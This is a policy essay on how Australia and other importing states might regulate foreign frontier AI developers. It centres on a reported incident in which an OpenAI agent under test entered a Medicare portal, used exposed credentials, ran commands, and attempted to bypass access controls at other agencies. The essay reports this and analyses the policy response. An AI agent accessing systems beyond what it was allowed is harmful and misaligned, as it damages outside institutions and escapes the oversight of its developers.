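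IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, reports that the model retrieved internal files and credentials as well as statistics, and that it ran commands and wrote files. OpenAI's models had also accessed the sites of three other Australian public bodies. At the Victorian health department, they used an exposed access key to query a reporting system. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried to get past access controls but failed, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

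The delay angered the government more than the loss of data did. The model entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while checking earlier tests after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a general address that staff checked only once a day. Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until the company briefed them on 22 September.

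Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion, and the country learned of it from OpenAI nearly three months later. A victim state usually knows that it has been harmed, even if it cannot prove who did it. The Dutch could taste the salt in their water, and Norwegians could see that their lakes had no fish.

### The complaint and the hearing

Albanese complained to Altman by telephone on 24 September, while both were in New York for the UN General Assembly. He said the company had taken "way too long" to inform his government. He then gave a speech at the UN calling for tighter AI regulation, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*.

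In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the incident. It promised more monitoring, technical help for the affected agencies and an Australian task force of independent experts. Albanese welcomed the apology and called the company constructive.

An Australian parliamentary committee already holding an inquiry into AI called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence (AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman declined and sent Jason Kwon, his chief strategy officer, to the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would now report breaches immediately, even if it had only partial information (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids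 full public glare*).

He explained that staff had looked for technical contacts because they had treated the breach as a technical matter. He also disclosed that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack the week before, this time within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches in Australia, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

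Both companies told the inquiry they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently at their discretion (CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Kwon said such a law would set clear expectations. Their support is useful, but reporting is probably the least demanding duty a government could impose on them, since it requires a company to describe what went wrong, not to change how it trains a model or delay a release. DuPont likewise supported a limit on CFCs in 1986 that fell well short of the cuts the US government wanted.

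### The planned law

Australia was planning to regulate AI before it knew about the Medicare breach. The government had shelved ten proposed "mandatory guardrails" in December 2025 (Johnson 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*), but it changed direction in July 2026 and promised a set of national standards (Prime Minister of Australia, *AI in Australia's interests*). The public was already wary. In an August survey, 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity.

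The breach made the plans more specific. A rapid review led by the prime minister's department produced 18 recommendations, and on 10 November the government said it accepted all of them. It also announced that it would legislate to require every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia to keep its models secure throughout development, manage serious risks, publish its safety frameworks and let outsiders evaluate its models.

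None of this is law yet. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has published no draft bill or start date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government plans to give more details by the end of 2026 and introduce the legislation in 2027.

| Measure | Government's position in November 2026 | Still undecided |
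|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulator | Will propose it in the legislation | Which companies and models it will cover |
| Independent evaluation | Mandatory, with tests by Australia's AI Safety Institute | How much access evaluators will get |
| Incident reports | Mandatory and "rapid" | The deadline, and what counts as an incident |
| Fines and other penalties | "Significant" | The amounts, and whether directors will be liable |
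| "Failure to prevent" offence | Accepted a recommendation to consider it | Whether to create it |

The criminal offence is the least certain of these measures, because the recommendation is only to consider it, and the government could accept that recommendation and still decide against the offence. As the review describes it, a company would be guilty if it developed a model that did something harmful and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would apparently not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

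That argument may have protected OpenAI. When the government set up its task force in September, officials thought the company was unlikely to have broken Australian law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The federal police later said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law, and no court has considered whether it broke the law.

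If regulators can fine a company on the basis of its own report, staff who discover a breach have a reason to describe it vaguely or decide it is too minor to mention. But if reporting gives complete protection, a careless company can avoid punishment by reporting its own breach. The parliamentary committee proposes a compromise in its final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. Regulators could not use information from certain compulsory reports to penalise the company, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties for what they found.

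This compromise works only if investigators can find evidence themselves. In the Medicare case, most of the evidence about the model's behaviour was on OpenAI's computers, and the Australian authorities had missed the intrusion. The protection could therefore amount to near immunity unless regulators also had a right to inspect the company's records.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If Australia had required companies to report incidents within 48 hours of discovering them, OpenAI would have had to tell the government in mid-August, more than three weeks before it did so on 10 September. But the company did not know about the breach for the first eight weeks. To shorten that period, the law would have to require companies to monitor their tests, as OpenAI says it now does in real time.

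### What Australia can enforce alone

Australia can set conditions for companies that do business on its territory without anyone's consent. It can also fine them, and fines are easier to collect from a company with property in the country. OpenAI has customers in Australia and is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Australia's proposed duties cover a model's development as well as its release, so they could apply to an internal model like the one that entered the portal.

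However, Australian officials have no authority to inspect a laboratory in California. They could make access a condition of selling in Australia, but a company might refuse if it valued the Australian market less than keeping outsiders away from its unreleased models. The committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to each developer, and suggests that companies training abroad could comply through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia's institute already has an agreement with its British counterpart to share research and develop testing methods, according to the UK government. Using the network would spare companies a separate inspection by every country, but an institute abroad can give Australia only as much access as the developer or its host state allows.

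If a company left Australia instead of complying, Australians would lose its products but still be exposed to its agents. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not a product, and it did not need Australian customers to reach the site. China could keep out foreign waste by closing its ports, but Australia cannot keep foreign agents off its public websites by closing its market. A ban could still deter a company that wanted to keep its Australian sales.

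Australia would also suffer if it lost the models. Its signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, uses the most advanced American ones. The agency's head, Abigail Bradshaw, told the inquiry that this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". She also said her agency had been learning about escaped agents largely from the media and voluntary conversations (Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia*). In June, American export controls had briefly cut Australian researchers and companies off from the most advanced models, as the Australian Academy of Science complains in its *Submission*.

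Several departments therefore want American companies to train their models in Australia, which would give the government what officials call "access and influence". Training there would put some of the staff and computers within reach of Australian law. The committee also suggested requiring companies that train in Australia to give the Signals Directorate early access to new models, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

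The companies' main objection is to copyright law, which prevents them from training in Australia on Australian books and music without permission. The government has refused to exempt them, but it is considering a system that would let them use the material if they made payment deals with enough rights holders. Looser copyright rules would reward companies for bringing training within Australian jurisdiction. Part of the burden would fall on writers and musicians, and the head of the recording industry's association told the inquiry that artists would be "roadkill in the rush to this AI deal".

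Training models in Australia would not necessarily make Australian websites safer, since a model can reach them as easily from California as from Sydney. It would help only if Australian officials supervised the training better than anyone does now, and only for models trained there. It would also make Australia a host state, so if an agent trained in Sydney broke into a New Zealand government website, New Zealand could make the same requests of Australia that Australia now makes of others.

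The government can also secure its own systems better without anyone else's cooperation. It closed the Medicare portal and moved the data somewhere more secure. Marles admitted that the information had not been behind "a particularly high fence". HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* reports that the agency's security had fallen short of current best practice, although Marles said the unpublished review found Australia's protections good overall. The victim pays for this kind of protection, as the Dutch growers did when they switched to rainwater.

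### The response from Washington

News reports of the November announcement mention neither a reaction from the US government nor a protest to Washington, though Albanese had complained to OpenAI. On the day Albanese disclosed the breach, President Trump, who was about to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, said both countries agreed that AI needed no new controls (Hürriyet Daily News' *Australia PM criticizes OpenAI over security breach*). His remark suggests how he would have answered a request for American rules, though he was not responding to Australia.

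The earlier friction over copyright that CNA describes was with American companies rather than their government. Five days after Albanese announced the regulator, Australia and the United States both signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, so the plan evidently did not stop them cooperating. The US government may have had no objection, or it may have seen no reason to object before a bill defined which companies it would cover and how much access they must give.

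### Would Australia have a claim against the United States?

Australia has not made a claim under the no-harm rule. If it did, it would first have to show that the rule covers software, because the International Law Commission's 2001 articles cover only the physical consequences of an activity. The commission wanted to exclude policies such as raising interest rates, and an Australian lawyer could argue that breaking into a computer is much more like trespass. The model also changed something in Australia by writing files to the system. The United States would reply that copying statistics does not injure people, property or the environment, and that governments never agreed to extend a rule about fumes and floods to information.

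The damage would be a bigger obstacle, because it may not reach even the articles' fairly low threshold of "significant" harm. The information was not sensitive, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. The clearest losses were the cost of the investigation and of moving the data, but the Trail tribunal refused to reimburse the United States for its investigations. The stolen credentials might have allowed something worse, but there is no public evidence that anyone used them elsewhere. On the known facts, the lack of significant harm would probably be enough to defeat a claim for compensation.

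Australia could avoid part of this problem by complaining about the risk rather than the damage. The articles also cover a small chance of disaster. Australia could argue that training agents with internet access creates one, since the next agent might enter a hospital's systems or an electricity grid. It would need to show that this danger was real and that the United States had failed to supervise the training. Even if Australia won, it would get a finding that the United States should regulate, and little or no money.

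Australia would also have to prove that the US government failed to exercise due diligence, not just that OpenAI was careless. American officials could say that they had no warning in June, since OpenAI did not discover the breach until August. They could add that Australia had shelved its own mandatory guardrails six months earlier, so it could hardly claim that every responsible government had such rules. In response, Australia could cite the Alabama arbitration, in which Britain's inadequate laws were no excuse, and the higher standard that the commission expects of rich states.

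These arguments will become stronger for Australia with each incident. By the time of the second hack in New South Wales, the Hugging Face attack was public and Australia's prime minister had complained in New York about the Medicare breach, so the United States could no longer say the danger was unforeseeable. However, the sources do not show how much damage the second hack did. Australia would also still need a court to hear its case, and the United States would have to agree to this, as Canada did over the Trail smelter.

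A treaty on compensation could remove some of these obstacles. States could agree that a developer must pay for damage its agents cause abroad, even if it wasn't careless, and that the host state must ensure the developer can pay, for instance by requiring insurance. A victim would then have to prove only that the agent caused the loss, which would have been fairly easy in the Medicare case because OpenAI admitted it.

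The treaty would have to list the losses it covered. Australia would get almost nothing if it paid only for injuries and damaged property, but could recover its main costs if it also paid for investigating a breach and securing the system afterwards. OpenAI might object that the agency should have had better security in any case. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the Alsatian mines about the growers' desalination equipment.

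The treaty would be difficult to secure because it would need the consent of the host states, whose companies would make most of the payments. The Basel Convention's protocol on compensation was not in force eleven years after the members adopted it. Australia could instead make developers liable under its own law as a condition of operating there. It could then seek payment from their Australian assets without asking the US government, although it would be much harder to collect from a developer with no business in Australia.

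## Whether the states that host AI developers would block rules

Any treaty on how companies build or test frontier models would need the consent of the states with legal authority over those companies. American officials told the UN in 2026 that they would not accept international control of AI. But that autumn the United States agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, and by November its president was talking about "moderate regulations". A host state may block one rule and accept another, depending on how much the rule would burden it and who would enforce it.

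### The two main hosts, and Britain and France

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are American, and their closest rivals are Chinese. In November, President Trump ranked the United States first and China second and suggested that no other country was close (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who handles the AI talks with China, said in October that Chinese models were "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). His figure is rough, and he has reason to stress both the American lead and the Chinese threat.

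Computing power is concentrated too. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their dataset in March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and companies have built much more since, so these shares are only a rough guide to the current distribution.

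Britain and France host some development but import most of the leading models they use. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American. Britain could regulate the researchers there, but Google could then move sensitive work to California. Britain's AI Security Institute also needs American developers to agree to let it test their models, which gives the government a reason not to quarrel with them.

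France hosts Mistral AI, which is much smaller than the leading American developers. A testing rule that applied only in France would handicap Mistral, while a worldwide rule would also bind its larger competitors. This may be one reason France has pressed for common rules.

### What the hosts fear to lose

Trump sees the AI industry as critical to global competition and as driving the American stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that this investment has sped up the economy and increased the savings of higher-income Americans. The United States would bear most of the losses from a rule that slowed the industry,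 while other countries would share the added safety.

The president also has close ties to the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he personally lobbied the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned earlier that month.

On 26 September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Three days later he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

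His government's other fear is that China will catch up. In June Bessent called this America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to the headline of Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In November he argued that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. By this reasoning, a safety rule that slowed only American companies could make the country less safe.

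Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, and a new US law requires it to spend two months on outside tests before each release. If China has no such law, the lead in released products shrinks to four months. If both countries require the tests, the lead stays at six months. The United States therefore gives up much less by adopting the rule when China applies it too, but only if each government can tell whether the other's tests are real.

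A shared rule would still not satisfy every American objection. After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in November, Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. A cheaper rule could meet that objection to cost. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (superintelligence) reports that he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". This second objection is about who makes the rule, so the United States could refuse even a cheap testing standard from a UN agency but accept a similar one that it had negotiated with China.

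### American pressure on Canadian and European digital rules

A host state can also penalise countries that regulate its companies on their own. The Trump administration has done this mainly over digital taxes and rules for online platforms. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against American companies.

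The European Union held out longer. In December 2025 the European Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets. The State Department then barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the law.

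The Commission condemned the visa bans, asked Washington to explain them and said it would defend the EU's right to make its own rules. Despite the threats, it continued enforcement, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexualised images people had made with Grok, Musk's AI model.

The Commission did retreat on part of its AI law in November 2025, when it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Large European companies had been asking for a delay, and the proposal came before the visa bans, so it is weak evidence that American pressure worked. The law's duties for general-purpose models, which matter more to frontier developers, had already taken effect in August.

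Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so it had much more to lose from a trade dispute than the EU did. If a country like Australia regulates frontier developers by itself, its exposure to American trade will probably affect how long it can resist US pressure. However, these disputes were about taxes and social media, and the US government may care either less or much more about a duty to test AI models.

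### Harm at home

The United States is also harmed by the models its companies develop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. An American rule that prevented such incidents would protect Americans as well as foreigners, much as sulphur cuts protected lakes in both Maine and Canada.

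China's ruling party wants tight control over information, which gives it reasons to regulate AI even if no other country asks it to. Bessent told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this helped the Chinese government realise how powerful the technology was. His account needs some caution because he was describing another government's thinking. Brown also reports that China's spy chief warned in September that AI could be used for "cognitive" warfare against the government.

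These dangers make a case for domestic rules, but a host may still not want a treaty. The United States could require better monitoring of AI agents without sharing the results with other countries. It could also spend more on protecting its own systems, as Bessent has urged, but that would not protect hospitals or ministries abroad.

### What the developers want

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Musk also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, while Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger of runaway AI. OpenAI asked that month for mandatory national safety rules. These requests from part of the industry weaken the claim that a host state must resist regulation to protect its industry.

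It is much less clear which rules the companies would accept. AP notes that many AI leaders want governments to help supervise development, but that nobody knows how much oversight those leaders would tolerate. A developer that fears its competitors may sincerely want a slower pace for everyone and still refuse to slow down alone.

A national law could also free companies from stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would cover only companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations in total. The original text would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, announced a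 change that would let stronger state laws survive.

This change would make the federal law a national minimum rather than a limit on what states can require. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a single national standard. Its position on the revised bill would be better evidence of the industry's aims than general support for regulation is.

### Congress and the states

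Trump's Democratic opponents will soon control Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the midterm elections. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm found support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to follow safety frameworks. Other proposals range from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence.

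The president can still veto a bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to favour light regulation, which his employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, also prefers. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That is difficult but not hopeless, because the issue divides Republicans too.

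US states can act sooner, and they enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, by a trade group's count. That year California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a similar bill that would also protect employees who disclose problems.

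California's law is useful to importers in a way that Australia's could not be, because it applies where much of the work happens and state officials can enforce it without a foreign government's permission. But companies send the incident reports to California, which has no general duty to pass them on to the foreign country whose website an agent has entered.

Trump has tried to limit US states' regulation of AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge their AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with laws he considered onerous. The Senate, however, had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. US authorities are therefore divided, and a foreign government that gets nothing from the White House may find allies in California's government or the Senate.

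### Self-policing under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, and tries to ensure that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
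- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- A committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

These measures resemble some of what importers have requested, including outside evaluation, but the Accord gives importers no power to insist on it. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will develop the standards among themselves. The auditors report to the board, so a company could discover a serious weakness without any government learning of it.

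Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He also argued that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. Those agencies can investigate crimes, but they do not routinely check models before release.

This is good evidence that the administration prefers supervision by the companies themselves, but weaker evidence that it would veto a modest law, because according to the text "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The Accord could lead to such a law if companies find the audits tolerable. It could also become a reason to delay one, much as Britain used the 1979 air pollution convention to argue against binding sulphur cuts.

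### What the talks with China have produced

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The preparatory talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the risk that terrorists or other non-state groups might use AI for cyber or biological attacks.

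In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two governments had agreed to set up the channel and expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. A later article, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the governments had agreed only in principle to explore a system for notifying each other, and that its scope was still unclear.

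The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and said the technology must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but does not report what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start.

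Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. VOA points out that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. An unwritten understanding may still influence commanders, but other countries cannot check it or hold either leader to specific wording.

So far the talks have produced promises to share information and negotiate further, but no rule for any developer. Meanwhile the rivalry has continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and China threatened countermeasures.

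Still, Trump publicly refused new guardrails in September but announced joint ones in November. In between, his party lost both houses of Congress in elections in which AI was a major issue. He also faced a series of technology outages and replaced the White House cyber director. The timing suggests that domestic trouble made him more willing to accept some regulation, although he may also have wanted a result to show from his trip.

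### Four kinds of rule, ranked by cost

"AI regulation" covers duties that would burden a host state to very different degrees. The table ranks four of them roughly from least to most burdensome.

| Rule | Main cost to the host | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Embarrassment, and disclosure of security weaknesses | Agreed to a channel with China; no general duty to warn other states | Agreed to the same channel |
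| Testing before release | Delay, and outsiders' access to unreleased models | Voluntary at home; expects to exchange methods with China | Requires security assessments for many public AI services; has not accepted foreign testing |
| Liability for harm abroad | Compensation, in amounts nobody can predict | Not addressed in the talks | Not addressed in the talks |
| Limits on development | Lost income and a possible loss of the lead | Refused | Not addressed, beyond a general call for human control |

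Incident notice is the least burdensome rule, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report incidents. The United States could extend incident notice to every affected country without slowing its developers, although its security agencies might object if a report revealed an unpatched flaw in American systems.

Host states have more to lose from testing, and how much depends on who does it. Bessent says the US government's reviews of models are voluntary but that it reserves the right to intervene if a laboratory goes ahead despite safety concerns. The United States therefore accepts the idea of a government check. Admitting a foreign inspector would be riskier, because the inspector might learn how to copy or attack the model. China's existing assessments mostly cover content and control of public opinion, so they would not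 reassure a foreign government worried about hacking.

Liability could belong above testing in the table, because it costs a developer nothing if its model does no harm, while the developer pays for tests every time. But if a single AI agent shut down a power grid, its developer could owe more than it owns. A host state might accept a treaty that capped the payments, and companies might even prefer a known cap to lawsuits in many countries.

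Limits on development are the hardest of the four rules to obtain. When an interviewer asked Bessent about executives who feared losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down," which leaves the decision with the companies. A few members of Congress, including the Democrat Yassamin Ansari, want the government to pause advanced development, but Trump has promised the opposite. An agreement with China would remove one objection to limits, since neither country would fall behind, but it would require more intrusive inspections than the other three rules would.

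### What importing states could withhold

Middle powers are countries that have some influence but cannot match the United States or China. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) argue that these countries could form a binding agreement without waiting for either superpower to cooperate. Members would use trade measures to pressure countries outside it. Andrea Miotti, a co-author, leads ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. The paper's goal is more ambitious than most importing governments have endorsed, but the same methods could serve a narrower demand, such as incident notice or outside testing.

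Market access is the easiest of these tools to use. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and several American developers signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with its AI law, though Meta refused. A country with 2 per cent of a developer's customers has little influence alone, but a group of countries with 30 per cent could make it costly to refuse outside tests. If the developer's host state forbids the tests, the developer may be unable to comply, and the importing countries would lose the models without learning anything about them.

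Chip-making equipment and memory look like stronger tools. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. If these countries stopped their exports, American developers would eventually run short of new hardware.

The effect would be slow, because existing data centres would keep working. It would also fall first on Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips and depends on American support for its defence. ASML's machines contain American technology, which has helped Washington influence where the company may sell them. In June Seth reported that Bessent had warned that the United States would retaliate against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains". He was speaking mainly about China, but the Netherlands could expect a similar response. Japan and South Korea would be turning against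 an American-led partnership to secure the AI supply chain, which they have only just joined.

Sites for data centres became more valuable as Americans turned against having data centres nearby. In November, voters passed more than 40 local measures restricting them. Trump had suggested in September that continued opposition could force data centres overseas. An importing state with cheap electricity might then have allowed one on condition that the state's own inspectors could examine the models trained there.

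Trump has since said that he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, importers will have no sites to bargain with. Even without the ban, countries would compete for the investment, and a developer could choose the country with the weakest conditions, as waste traders did in the 1980s. Importers would need to agree on minimum conditions before any of them accepted a site.

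Governments could also buy AI services together and refuse any supplier that rejected outside evaluation. They would not have to legislate for the whole market, and a public buyer may set conditions like any other customer. But the United States can offer early access to countries that stay out of the group, and a health ministry or cyber agency may find that hard to refuse. The group would have more bargaining power if it could turn to another supplier, such as Mistral or a Chinese developer of open models. However, Bessent complains that the Chinese models lack guardrails, and a government that bought them to punish unsafe American developers could end up with a less safe model.

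All four tools work better when combined and when many countries take part, but each country would be tempted to leave the confrontation to the others and keep its American models and trade. Amadori and colleagues call the alternative a "vassal's wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes the superpower will respect its sovereignty. Several importers are already close to making this wager on cyber defence.

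### A deal between the hosts

Trump described the planned guardrails as something for "the two of us", meaning himself and Xi, and portrayed the United States and China as the only leading countries in AI. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, but Bessent had said something similar in May. He planned to put American practices and values into the rules, "and then roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

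Importers would benefit from some of the rules the hosts might agree on. If both host countries made developers monitor their agents, those agents would be less likely to break into computers anywhere. Canada benefited similarly from an American acid rain law, though it had no part in setting the law's targets. Two governments can also reach an agreement faster than 193, and a rule that already bound the main developers would be easier for other countries to adopt than one the hosts had rejected.

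The host states may address the harms they fear from each other and neglect harms to other countries. The United States could use a private channel to warn Beijing about an escaped American AI agent without telling the country whose hospital it had entered. Egypt and Sudan left Ethiopia out of their 1959 Nile agreement, but Ethiopia could at least build a dam later. Most countries that import AI have no comparable way to change their situation.

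The two host states might also agree to restrict who can use advanced models. Bessent worries that anyone can obtain powerful Chinese open models, and China may come to share this concern if criminals or dissidents use them. Limits on open models could reduce attacks on importing states, but would also remove the cheapest alternative to American services and leave those states more dependent on the companies they want to regulate.

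Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Importing states in the G20 could ask for access to the incident channel while its terms are still open. Granting it would take the two host states little extra work, since they would already be preparing the warnings for each other, and they would find it hard to justify a refusal as a defence of innovation.
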